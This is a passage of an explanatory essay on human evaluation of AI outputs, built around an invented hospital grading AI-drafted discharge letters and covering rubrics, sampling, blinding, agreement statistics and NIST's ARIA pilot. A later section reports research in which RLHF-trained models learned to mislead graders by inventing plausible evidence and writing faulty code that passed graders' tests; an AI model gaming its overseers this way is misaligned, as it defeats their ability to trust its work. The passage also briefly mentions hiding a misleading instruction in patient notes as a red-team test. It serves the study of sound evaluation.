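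About one patient in ten is at high risk from a mistake, perhaps because they take insulin or a blood thinner, or are waiting for an important test result. The random sample will include only about 36 of these patients, too few to learn much about severe errors. The hospital therefore adds the other 264 high-risk patients it discharges during the six weeks, bringing the number of high-risk patients to 300 and the total sample to 624.

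### Agreeing on what a good letter is

Wallach and colleagues distinguish four levels of measurement. The first is the background concept, which here includes everything people might mean by "a good discharge letter". The second is the systematized concept, an explicit definition that connects the concept to things people can observe. The third consists of the measurement instruments, such as a rubric, instructions for graders and a rule for combining their answers. The fourth consists of the measurements.

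They think AI researchers often jump from the first level to the third. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks of stereotyping, define a stereotype only in general terms. Crowdworkers had to decide for themselves, for instance, whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype, so it is unclear what a score on either benchmark measures.

To settle the second level, the hospital brings together family doctors, a community pharmacist, a care-home nurse and some former patients. The family doctors want a list of tasks at the top of the letter, as the Californian physicians in Chatterton and colleagues' interviews did. The nurse notices that nobody has mentioned wound care. The group agrees that a good letter lets someone who has never met the patient find out what happened, what changed, and who has to do what by when. They also agree that everything in the letter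 should match the hospital's record.

Wallach and colleagues see a major advantage in keeping definition and scoring separate. A nurse can point out a gap in a definition without understanding how the scoring works, but would find the same gap much harder to spot in a finished scoring program.

### Writing and piloting the rubric

The hospital turns the definition into questions for graders. Graders can answer some questions from the letter alone, but for others they also need the patient's record, because they can't tell from a letter what it leaves out.

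| Criterion | Question for the grader | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Next steps | Can you list what you have to do, and by when? | Letter |
| Responsibility | Does the letter name someone responsible for each step? | Letter |
| Overall verdict | Would you use this letter without phoning the hospital? | Letter |
| Medicines | Does every change match the record and come with a reason? | Letter and record |
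| Omissions | Does the record contain something important that the letter leaves out? | Letter and record |
| Unsupported statements | Does the letter state anything important that the record doesn't support? | Letter and record |
| Severe error | Could acting on this letter seriously harm the patient? | Letter and record |

The rubric combines separate criteria with an overall verdict because the criteria show what to fix, while the verdict can capture a fault that nobody thought to list. In the Dutch hospital study, the AI's summaries had a lower median score than the doctors' for completeness (4.5 against 5) and a higher one for conciseness (5 against 4.5). The median totals were equal, so the totals alone would have hidden these differences. Mehri and colleagues also asked for a verdict on trust, and 3.1% of the AI summaries were rejected.

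The hospital counts a letter as usable only if it passes every criterion. If the hospital added up points instead, a letter that left out a blood test could make up for it by being short and clear. The instructions also list the small slips that graders should ignore.

*Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, a study of summaries for newborns leaving intensive care, sorts errors in a similar way. It compares each part of a summary with the full record and classifies errors as omissions, unsupported assertions or contradictions. Clinicians helped design and validate the rubric, but an automated grader did the scoring.

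Before the real grading starts, several people try the rubric on 20 letters that are not in the sample. They might find that only half of them count a stopped painkiller as a change of medicine, in which case the hospital adds an example to the instructions. Wallach and colleagues recommend both examples and counterexamples, followed by training and pilot studies.

A pilot also shows how often graders can't answer. In the pilot of the Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme, run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), people graded conversations with AI applications. When graders had to decide whether an application had broken its rules, they answered "unable to determine" in 111 of 741 cases, or 15% (NIST, 2025). Of the definite answers, 29% reported a violation. In a second set, which NIST calls calibrated, all the answers were definite and 18% reported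 a violation. The second set is smaller and may cover different conversations, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of calibration. But it is large enough that an evaluator should report how graders reached their final answers.

### Graders, comparison letters and blinding

Graders can be subject experts, people whom the system affects, or crowdworkers, who are cheaper but may need more training. In the hospital's evaluation, family doctors answer the questions that need only the letter, because they will rely on it. Pharmacists and doctors from other wards compare the letters with the records. Patients could judge whether a letter is easy to understand, but most couldn't tell whether a dose was right.

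The hospital also mixes in the letters that its own doctors wrote for 100 of the 360 randomly chosen patients. These provide a human baseline, like the merged pull requests in METR's study, and show how strict the graders are. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, a 2026 study of ward-round records for patients with acute poisoning, shows why this baseline is necessary. GPT-5.1's records contained an average of 0.24 fabrications each, slightly fewer than the 0.28 in the physicians' own records, but 1.45 omissions, compared with 0.68 for the physicians. Without the physicians' records, an evaluator might have tried to reduce fabrications rather than omissions.

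Grading each letter on its own shows whether it meets the standard, but can miss small differences between letters. For the 100 patients with two letters, a separate group of family doctors therefore reads both and picks the one they would rather receive. Pairwise comparison is usually easier than grading, but it doesn't show whether either letter meets the standard. A hospital that only wanted to choose between two models might use pairwise comparison alone.

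To blind the graders, the hospital puts every letter into the same template and removes signatures and times. Graders may still recognize AI drafts by their style, so after grading, each grader guesses which letters began as AI drafts. If half the letters did and graders guess right about half the time, the blinding has probably worked. If they are right 80% of the time, they could often tell which letters were which, and their opinions of AI may have influenced their grades.

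### Second readings and disagreements

A second person independently grades a random fifth of the 360 letters, which shows how much the result depends on the grader. For estimating an average, grading new letters is usually a better use of the remaining effort than grading more letters twice. But severe errors are rare and a single reader can easily overlook one, so two people check every high-risk patient's letter against the record.

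When two graders disagree, a third looks at the letter and the record and decides. The hospital keeps the original grades, since a discussion can hide disagreement if the junior doctor gives way to the senior one. The third grader also rechecks some letters that both graders passed, in case they missed an error.

### What the numbers can support

Graders find 288 of the 360 randomly chosen letters (80%) usable. The 95% interval, which allows for the similarity between letters from the same doctor, runs from 75% to 85%, so the edited drafts just meet the hospital's first condition.

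The hospital can't simply pool all 624 letters. Only 70% of the high-risk patients' letters are usable, and these patients make up nearly half of the full set, so pooling would give 76%. To use every letter, the hospital has to weight the two groups by their real shares of discharges:

0.9 × 81% + 0.1 × 70% ≈ 80%.

Eighty-two of the doctors' own 100 letters are usable, a rate two percentage points higher than the drafts'. That difference is uncertain by about 9 points in either direction, mostly because there are so few doctors' letters, so the drafts could be anywhere from 11 points worse to 7 points better. If the hospital's decision had depended on the drafts matching the doctors' letters, the hospital should have graded a doctor's letter for every patient.

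In the pairwise comparison, family doctors prefer the edited AI draft for 60 of the 100 patients. The 95% interval for that share is roughly 50% to 69%, so the doctors may have hardly any preference. The same share in 200 pairs would narrow the interval to about 53% to 67%.

Graders find no severe errors in the 300 high-risk patients' letters. If the true rate is p, the probability of finding none is

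(1 − p)³⁰⁰,

which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The upper 95% limit is therefore still about 1%, despite a perfect record. (A handy approximation for this limit is 3 / n.) At this hospital, a rate of 1% would mean one dangerous letter every two weeks.

This limit assumes that graders notice every severe error, but they caught only 70% of the severe errors the hospital had planted in some extra letters. The upper limit rises to about 3 / (0.7 × 300), or 1.4%, so the second condition fails. The hospital follows the rule it wrote at the start and introduces drafts for everyone except high-risk patients. It keeps grading drafts for high-risk patients without sending them, and about 130 more without a severe error would lower the limit to 1%.

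An average quality score could not have led to this decision, because a model whose letters are mostly excellent but occasionally dangerous can have the same average as one whose letters are all mediocre but safe.

### Follow-up after release

Once the hospital sends the letters, it can measure their consequences. It randomly assigns patients to receive edited drafts or doctors' own letters, then checks whether the blood tests requested in the letters take place on time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in on-time tests from 80% to 85%, it would need about 900 patients with such requests in each group. Detecting a fall in readmissions from 15% to 14% would take more than 19,000 per group. Timely blood tests matter less to patients than readmission does, but this hospital can realistically measure the effect on them.

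Evaluators can also use the results to test the rubric. According to Wallach and colleagues, one kind of evidence that a measurement is valid is that it predicts related events. If family doctors phone the hospital just as often about letters that the graders passed as about letters they failed, the rubric probably misses something that matters to the doctors. Another kind is that the measurement doesn't merely track something else. If grades rise and fall with the length of a letter, graders may be rewarding length.

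Weidinger and colleagues propose an "evaluation science" that includes regular monitoring and draws on older fields such as medicine and car safety. They want metrics that apply to real use and are repeatedly refined, and institutions that support the work. Drug regulators, for example, test medicines before approval and collect reports of side effects afterwards. These reports helped reveal heart inflammation in some young men after COVID-19 vaccination, which led to a warning and a change in the recommended dosage for the group most affected.

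The hospital can give family doctors a simple way to report bad letters. It also grades a random sample of letters every month and repeats a larger part of the evaluation whenever the provider changes the model.

The standard may change. Weidinger and colleagues note that European regulators broadened the idea of a car's crashworthiness to include the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. Similarly, if the hospital finds that many patients read their letters, it might add a criterion for plain language.

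### The same choices in other evaluations

*Dimensions of Generative AI Evaluation Design* (Dow, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) describes any evaluation by seven choices. It applies these to three studies, by OpenAI, the research organisation RAND and Google DeepMind, of whether AI could help someone create a biological threat. The hospital's evaluation can be described by the same seven choices.

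| Choice | Invented hospital | RAND | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Hospital wards | Computer lab | Computer lab |
| Type of task | Open-ended, partly subjective | Open-ended, subjective | Open-ended, subjective |
| Source of inputs | Real patient records | Participants | Evaluators |
| Interaction | One draft, which a doctor edits | Repeated | Single request |
| Duration | Six weeks, then monitoring | More than one session | One session |
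| Measure | Rates of usable letters and severe errors | Feasibility with and without AI | Rate of problematic answers |
| Scoring | Human experts | Human experts | Human experts |

RAND and Google DeepMind studied the same danger but measured different things, so neither result can replace the other. RAND compared people who had AI with people who had only the internet, so its design can measure what AI adds. Google DeepMind's evaluators questioned the model themselves, which gives a more direct view of the model because differences between participants can't affect the result.

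Dow and colleagues warn that such a short list may make evaluation look simpler than it is. The list has no entry for sampling or blinding, for example, so a hospital could make all seven choices sensibly and still hand-pick nine easy cases or tell the graders which letters came from the model.

### ARIA's three levels of testing

ARIA is a government attempt to put similar ideas into practice. According to NIST's *AI Evaluations* (2024), one of ARIA's aims is to close gaps that make it hard to generalise from tests to the real world. ARIA evaluates applications at three levels. Model testing uses a fixed set of prompts to check whether an application does what its developer claims. In red teaming, people try to make the application fail. In field testing, people use it as they normally would.

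*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot to which five organisations submitted seven applications. The applications planned trips, planned meals or discussed television series without giving away the plot. These harmless tasks stood in for more serious ones. A plot spoiler, for example, stood for confidential or dangerous information that a system should withhold.

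The red teamers came from the public. Any adult living in the United States could take part, and 457 people enrolled (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*). *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) gives detailed results for three applications, based on the opinions of 51 red teamers and 19 field testers and on expert grades for 196 sessions. Scores run from 0 to 10, and higher scores mean a greater risk that the application is invalid or unreliable.

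| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

The overall score is the worst of the three. If NIST had averaged them instead, the meal planner would have scored 4.2, so the choice of rule makes a big difference.

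The fixed prompts made the trip planner and the television guide look safer than they did in field testing, and made the meal planner look much riskier. Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the meal planner. Users may have missed problems that experts noticed, the model may handle isolated scripted prompts badly, or the prompts may not have resembled what people really ask. Each would call for a different response, and the pilot can't distinguish between them. The meal planner's high score is also based on few observations, and none of the scores has an uncertainty estimate. The results suggest that scripted tests can either understate or overstate the risk found in ordinary use, but they're weak evidence about these three applications.

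The hospital could use all three levels. Before the field test, it could run the model on a fixed set of old records with known difficulties, such as two notes that give different doses. Staff could then try to make the model fail, for example by hiding a misleading instruction in a patient's notes. These steps take little effort and might rule out a poor system before any doctor spends time editing its drafts.

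Bennet (2026) reports in *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* that a separate NIST programme will begin with quantum science, genomics and public safety. In November 2026 NIST also published a first draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, where "SI" is short for superintelligence, and asked for comments by 22 February.

### What one hospital's result is worth elsewhere

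A fair criticism is that all this work evaluates a model at only one hospital. Another hospital may have messier records, different patients or doctors who edit less carefully. Readers also can't use the result to rank models across uses, because a model that writes good discharge letters may be poor at planning meals. ARIA has the same limitation. NIST warns readers not to compare the scores of its three example applications, because each did a different task, and Greenberg and colleagues say the pilot can't be used to rank models.

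The objection hardly matters for the hospital's own decision, because the hospital needs to know whether these letters are good enough for its patients, and a ranking across many uses wouldn't show that. It is more serious for a regulator, or for a small clinic that can't grade hundreds of letters. With only 30 letters, a pass rate near 80% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, so the clinic could detect a disastrous system but not much more.

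Shared protocols are one way to measure how well results generalise. If ten hospitals sampled, blinded and graded letters in the same way, their results would show how much performance varies between hospitals. If pass rates ranged from 77% to 83%, an eleventh hospital would have good reason to expect a similar rate, but if they ranged from 55% to 95%, it would need to run its own full test. Shared protocols can also reduce each participant's work, which is partly why NIST uses common tasks, data and metrics in its evaluations.

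Hospitals could share data and grades but apply different standards, with one accepting a severe-error rate of 1% and another insisting on 0.1%. A NIST official told GovCIO Media & Research (*NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*) that both generalisable and context-specific evaluations are important, and that future versions of ARIA will similarly let organisations fit scores to their own tolerance for risk.

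Rubrics are also partly reusable. Omissions, unsupported statements and contradictions are faults in almost any summary of a record, whether it concerns a newborn baby or a legal case. What a summary must include depends much more on how it will be used. Wallach and colleagues therefore want evaluators to re-examine a measure's validity whenever they use it in a new context. A short pilot with local graders would often be enough to find the rubric items that need changing.

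General benchmarks can reduce the number of models to grade by hand, and the product teams that Hardy and colleagues interviewed used them this way. Even automatic testing can be expensive. Weidinger and colleagues report that running HELM, a broad collection of benchmarks, once on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and used 20,000 hours of processor time for the open ones. But a benchmark's developers can publish the scores for everyone, while each hospital has to pay for its own grading. A hospital could use published scores to choose two or three models, try them on old records, and save its family doctors' time for the most promising one.

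## How reliable human graders are

The invented hospital knew how often its graders missed severe errors because it had planted some. Evaluators rarely have such a figure. They more often publish how much their graders agreed with one another, and readers have to judge from that how much to trust the grades.

### Measuring agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict. It can be high even if neither grader reads carefully. Two doctors who each pass 90% of letters at random will both pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of them and both fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they will agree on 82% by chance.

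Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 when two graders always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. Suppose two doctors grade 100 letters and agree on 90.

| | Each doctor passes 90 letters | Each doctor passes 50 letters |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 85 | 45 |
| Both fail | 5 | 45 |
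| They disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Chance agreement | 82% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

At a kappa of 0.44, when one doctor fails a letter, the other also fails it only half the time, compared with 90% of the time at 0.80. A hospital that wants to catch bad letters therefore has reason to worry about a kappa of 0.44. The same pair of doctors could get 0.44 on a batch of mostly good letters and 0.80 on a mixed batch, so a lower kappa doesn't necessarily mean that a pair is less skilled.

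Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of graders and to incomplete sets of grades:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance.

Alpha also works for rating scales, where an evaluator can treat scores of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than scores of 1 and 5. With two graders and pass-or-fail verdicts, alpha is usually close to kappa. In the example, it would be 0.45 and 0.80.

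Graders can look more or less reliable depending on which measure of agreement is used. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), three experts answered multiple-choice questions about studies of microbes and cancer. At least two of the three gave the same answer 92% of the time, yet alpha was only 0.34. The researchers thought alpha didn't reflect the broader trend in their data. But three people choosing at random among three options would include a matching pair 78% of the time, so the 92% figure is less impressive than it looks.

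Chance agreement also depends on the kind of question. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reviewed how language researchers report human evaluations and tested how consistently their own coders read the papers. The coders matched an agreed answer on 81% of yes-or-no questions and 69% of questions with several options. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was almost identical, at 0.51 and 0.52, because a yes-or-no answer is easier to match by luck.

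When one verdict is very rare, every measure of agreement is hard to interpret. For *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), coders recorded whether papers gave the political orientation of the people who graded or labelled text. No paper in the sample did, so the coders agreed perfectly, but their agreement doesn't show whether they would have noticed a paper that did. Some researchers prefer a statistic called Gwet's AC1 for skewed data. It would be 0.88 for the doctors whose kappa was 0.44.

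Readers can learn little from an agreement score unless they know which statistic it is and what share of the items passed. Evaluators could avoid most of the confusion by publishing how many items both graders passed, how many both failed, and how many they disagreed on.

Agreement also isn't accuracy. Two doctors who never open the patient's record may agree perfectly that a letter leaves nothing out.

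### What grading errors do to the results

Suppose graders pass 90% of good letters and 20% of bad ones. If a share p of a model's letters is good, the share that passes is

0.9 · p + 0.2 · (1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.7 · p.

A model whose letters are good 60% of the time gets a pass rate of 62%, and one whose letters are good 80% of the time gets 76%. Both pass rates are within 4 points of the true rates, but the gap between the models shrinks from 20 points to 14, and detecting the smaller gap takes about twice as many letters.

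An evaluator who knows the two error rates can correct the pass rate by subtracting 0.2 and dividing the result by 0.7. To learn those rates, the evaluator needs some letters whose quality is already known.

The calculation assumes that graders make the same errors about both models. If they don't, the worse model can get the higher pass rate. Suppose graders pass 90% of the good letters from either model. Model A writes good letters 70% of the time and graders pass 20% of its bad ones, so its pass rate is 69%. Model B writes good letters only 60% of the time, but it writes so smoothly that graders pass half of its bad ones, so its pass rate is 74%.

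If bad letters are rare, false alarms are a bigger problem than missed bad letters. In a batch of 100 letters with two bad ones, these graders would reject about ten good letters and one or two bad ones. Most rejected letters would be fine, so it would be worth having another person check them before concluding that the model is poor.

### What averaging can and can't remove

Evaluators often respond to unreliable grades by hiring more graders. Whether that helps depends on what kind of error the graders make. A grade on a 100-point scale is roughly

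grade = quality + shared bias + individual error.

Averaging the scores of k independent graders divides the variance of their errors by k. If one grader's typical error is 10 points, the typical error of the average is 5 points with four graders and 2 with 25. But if every grader gives confident prose five extra points, its average score will be five points too high no matter how many graders there are.

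Individual graders can make large errors. For *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning in German law, reviewers graded solutions without knowing who or what had written them. The highest and lowest scores for the same solution were 23.9 points apart on average. The pooled score was still fairly reliable, at 0.84 on a scale where 1 means no random error.

A more extreme case comes from *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), in which 16 experts graded management advice from AI. The average correlation between two experts' grades was only 0.158. There is a standard formula for the reliability of an average of k graders whose grades have a correlation of r:

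k · r / (1 + (k − 1) · r).

With 16 graders and a correlation of 0.158, this comes to about 0.75. Graders who barely agree in pairs can therefore produce a reasonably stable average. Another 16 similar experts would probably produce similar averages, but if all 32 were too easily impressed by confident advice, the figures would not show it.

### Professionals and crowd workers

Machine translation provides some of the best evidence on who should grade, because researchers have had different groups grade the same texts. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) compared ten translations of each text, some from a 2020 competition and the rest by human translators. Crowd workers and professional translators rated each sentence on the same scale from 0 to 6. Another group of professionals marked each error and recorded its type and severity. A major error counted for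 five points, most minor errors for one, and a sentence too garbled to analyse for 25.

Crowd workers ranked one of two human translations from Chinese into English seventh out of ten, while professionals using the same scale ranked it second. For English into German, crowd workers ranked a deliberately free human paraphrase fifth. Professionals ranked it third, behind the other two human translations and ahead of every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues suspect that crowd workers favour literal translations because these are easier to check.

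The professionals' simple ratings and error marks produced much the same ranking of systems, so the choice of graders mattered more here than the grading method. The results of the two methods matched less closely on individual sentences. Marking errors also showed developers what to work on. In English-to-German, the machines lost about four times as many points as the human translators for mistranslated words and phrases.

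Professionals still differed in strictness. The strictest grader of the Chinese texts gave an average of 6.27 error points per sentence, and the most lenient gave 3.50. The best and worst machine systems were only 0.82 points apart, so a system assigned to the strictest grader would have looked far worse than the others. To prevent this, Freitag and colleagues had each grader mark all ten versions of the same documents.

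Translation systems have improved since 2020, but marking their errors is still difficult. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) cites results from a 2025 competition in which human annotators had an F1 score of 47% at marking exactly which characters of a translation were wrong. F1 combines the share of reference marks a person found with the share of that person's own marks that were right. Two careful translators may therefore rate a text similarly but disagree about where its errors are.

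### Fluent and confident writing

Untrained readers tend to judge what they can see quickly. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked 780 crowd workers to guess whether a person or a model had written each of five stories, news articles or recipes. Those who saw texts by GPT-2, a 2019 model, were right 57.9% of the time. Those who saw texts by its successor, GPT-3, were about as confident but were right 49.9% of the time, no better than chance.

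The graders' explanations mentioned form, such as spelling and style, nearly twice as often as content. Some took spelling mistakes as a sign of a human author and others as a sign of a machine, and agreement between graders, measured by alpha, was close to zero. Working through three examples with explanations raised accuracy to 55% and the share of comments about content from 25% to 50%, but agreement stayed low.

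Both models are long obsolete, and guessing who wrote a text is a different task from judging its quality. The result still matters for grading because the faults in good AI writing are mostly in the content, which these readers paid the least attention to.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of crowd workers scored the overall quality of answers from several models, and another group marked specific faults in the same answers. Refusals lowered the overall score most, while factual errors and misrepresenting the request lowered it much less. The workers who marked faults agreed very well about refusals (0.94 on Gwet's AC1) but less well about factual errors (0.64), which take more effort to check.

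Some of the answers were written for a different request, to test the graders' attention. Graders almost always rated these lower. But they also reported more factual errors in them, even though answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false. Hosking and colleagues think graders first form a general impression, which then influences their answers to the specific questions.

In a further experiment, hidden instructions made the models write either assertively or cautiously. The researchers carefully checked 300 answers themselves for each kind of error. Crowd workers missed many factual errors, and missed more of them in assertive answers. Averaging their ratings doesn't remove this bias, because the workers share it. The researchers were testing their own hypothesis, so they weren't neutral judges. The models date from 2023, but a confident tone can hide errors in a newer model's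 answers at least as well.

Recent studies suggest that even experts find some qualities hard to grade. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 AI-written research ideas without knowing which system had produced them. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.57, and they agreed least on whether an idea was sound. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts graded emotional support from chatbots. Kappa was 0.80 for how well an answer soothed the user but only 0.40 for a quality labelled "endorse" (95% interval 0.04 to 0.64). Reporting a single agreement figure for the whole rubric would have hidden that difference.

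### Graders who ask a chatbot

People hired for their human judgement may use a language model instead. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, had workers on the platform Amazon Mechanical Turk summarise research abstracts. They used keystroke data and a program trained to recognise AI text to estimate that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

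Summarising is an especially tempting task to give to a chatbot, and far more people use chatbots now than in 2023, so the estimate doesn't directly apply to graders in 2026. But graders who earn a fixed fee per item have the same reason to save time. If they paste a discharge letter into a chatbot and copy its grade, the evaluator is unknowingly paying for automated grading and can't tell which chatbot did it.

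Graders who copy their verdicts from a chatbot could make the grades look more reliable. Suppose two honest graders agree 70% of the time, and 40% of graders copy from the same chatbot. In 16% of random pairs, both graders will be copying and will always agree. If the other pairs still agree 70% of the time, overall agreement rises to about 75%, although fewer of the grades are independent. Known professionals who grade under supervision are a safer choice than anonymous workers, but they cost more.

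### Trying to repeat old evaluations

If a human evaluation is sound, another team that repeats it should reach similar conclusions. Belz, Thomson and colleagues planned to have several laboratories repeat a range of published studies, as they describe in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (2023). They searched two leading outlets for language research and found 177 papers from 2018 to 2022 that seemed to contain human evaluations. They excluded papers that turned out not to contain any, along with evaluations that would have needed rare specialists or cost more than $2,000, which left 116.

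Fewer than 5% of those papers gave enough public information for anyone to repeat the evaluation. In 59, the number of participants was unclear. The team wrote to the authors, and 39% replied. Many who replied couldn't help, most often because a student had left and nobody had kept the files. The team ended up with full details for 15 papers, or 13%.

They chose six experiments to repeat. While preparing them, they found errors or flaws in five, some serious enough to make the original conclusions unsafe. They therefore gave up on exact repeats. Instead, they planned to correct and standardise each experiment, then have two teams run the new version and compare their results with each other.

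In *ReproHum #0927-03*, Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser describe one of the repeats that did go ahead. They collected new ratings of how fluent a language model's text was, but couldn't reproduce the original result. Their participants were more inclined to prefer one system's text to another's. The researchers had limited information about the original study and recruited different people, so the failure doesn't show which result was wrong.

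Belz and colleagues excluded evaluations by medical doctors and other specialists, so the 13% is weak evidence about studies such as those at Penda's clinics. It applies to ordinary human evaluations in language research, which are still poorly documented. Mei and colleagues read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 and found that only about half included the graders' instructions or explained why the researchers chose the qualities they graded. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model to examine 2,667 grading and labelling tasks from 2018 to 2025. Recruitment methods were reported for 90.4% of the tasks, but whether people were trained was reported for only 18.7%.

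Papers documented how they evaluated models less well than how they created datasets. Researchers may have trained graders without mentioning it, so these figures measure only what papers reported. Still, a reader can't tell a careful evaluation from a careless one if both papers say only that "three annotators" graded the output.

### Models that learn to convince graders

The graders' weaknesses discussed so far do not depend on the model. Training on human approval can change that, because a model earns the same reward for convincing someone it is right as for being right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens without any intention to deceive.

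The researchers used two small models, each with seven billion parameters. One chose between two answers to questions about long passages and argued for its choice. The other wrote short programs. The researchers trained the first model with a reward for arguments that people found convincing. One version based the reward on ratings of similar arguments, and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests of each program because, in a pilot, people had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

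New graders then judged outputs from before and after this training, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Correct verdicts earned them more money.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts before | Wrong verdicts after | False passes before | False passes after |
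|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The false-pass columns cover only items the model got wrong both before and after training. The models' true accuracy barely rose, so nearly all of the increase in approval did not reflect more correct answers. After training, graders in the first row were wrong 58.5% of the time about a choice between two answers, which is worse than guessing.

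The trained question-answering model made up more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so graders relied more on tests, and its faulty programs often passed every test the graders wrote. The graders spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote slightly more varied tests, so they weren't putting in less effort.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being correct. Those models became more accurate and misled people much less often when they were wrong, which is good evidence that the flawed reward caused the problem. The size of the effect may be very different for current models, which are far larger and learn partly from automatic checks. But no automatic check fully covers a discharge letter, so a model that writes one may still have learned part of its style from what raters liked. OpenAI's sycophantic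 update to GPT-4o shows that rewards based on approval can also cause trouble in a product with millions of users.

### Whether time, tools or skill would solve it

Wen and colleagues' graders would probably have done much better with more time. They had three minutes, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,800 words, which would take about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. The correct answers came from people without a time limit, so people could evidently find them. A doctor who has three minutes to check a letter against a long hospital record is in much the same position.

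Tools help graders only if they expose the fault. In the pilot, students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, while the researchers' answer key used about 34. The researchers also tried a detector that checks a model's internal activity for signs of deception. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the models in this study.

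Greater skill ought to help too, as it did with the translators, but Wen and colleagues didn't compare graders of different ability. Eventually a model may do work that no available grader could do. If graders can barely tell good work from bad, passing 70% of the good and 65% of the bad, then by the earlier formula a true gap of 20 points between two models appears as a gap of 1 point. Detecting the smaller gap would take hundreds of times as many samples, which is impractical.

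People can sometimes assess work beyond their own ability. A client who couldn't build a 3D model can still open it and see that a part is missing, and a hospital can check whether a patient got the blood test that a letter asked for. These checks work because they are easier than the task. Where no such check exists, researchers in a field called scalable oversight are trying to create one, for example by splitting the work into smaller pieces or by having one model criticise another's answer in front of a human judge. Wen and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that most studies of these methods hadn't tested them on subtle, misleading errors, where graders need the most help.

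### When both graders are right

Graders sometimes disagree without either making a mistake. Two family doctors may both read a letter correctly but grade it differently, because one fails every letter that doesn't explain why a medicine changed, while the other only wants to know the new dose.

Graders can disagree widely even when they have similar training. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), three psychiatrists used the same rubric to score 360 AI responses to mental-health questions. The reliability of their scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the qualities they rated, below the 0.40 that researchers usually treat as a minimum. The psychiatrists agreed least about suicide and self-harm, where a bad answer could do the most damage, and most about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

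Interviews suggested that the graders had different ideas of what a good response was. Their scores also differed in consistent directions, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, which careless mistakes would be unlikely to produce. Suppose one psychiatrist thinks a response must firmly direct a suicidal person to emergency care and gives a gentler response a 2. Another thinks it's more important to keep the person talking and gives the same response a 5. The average of 3.5 represents neither opinion, and a developer who trained a model to raise the average wouldn't know whose standard it was learning.

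The researchers conclude that neither averaging nor a larger panel can resolve such differences. That seems right when experts want different things from a response. If one expert is consistently stricter, an evaluator can measure each grade relative to that grader's average, as in the translation competition. This makes comparisons between models fairer, but it removes the information needed to judge whether any response is good enough. Three psychiatrists are also too few to show how common each view is in the profession.

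Evaluators can often find out which kind of disagreement they have by showing each grader what the other noticed. If a doctor who passed a letter changes the verdict after being shown the abnormal blood result in the record, the pass was an oversight. If the doctor already knew about the result and still thinks the letter is acceptable, the two graders have different standards. Collecting written reasons before any discussion helps.

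The evaluator can then correct the oversights and report the remaining disagreement. A result such as "85% of letters pass if they only have to give the new dose, and 72% if they must also give a reason" is more useful than an average of the two, because the hospital can see that it has to choose a standard. Different standards may also partly explain why the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches that their colleagues had merged.

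Some differences of opinion don't deserve this treatment. For example, a doctor who passes a letter because they don't know that two drugs interact is wrong, even if they sincerely defend their decision.

### What makes grades more reliable

Evaluators choosing between models can grade more reliably, with little extra effort, by grading competing outputs together. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* cites a 2025 experiment in which annotators marked errors in two translations of the same text side by side. The annotators agreed more often about which translation was better, marked errors more consistently and were better at recognising translations of equal quality.

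The same paper cites another 2025 experiment, in which people corrected a program's error marks. They found errors that people working without the marks had missed, and took up to 12% less time. However, graders may stop looking where the program has marked nothing. An evaluator can test for this by leaving some texts unmarked and comparing what graders find in marked and unmarked texts.

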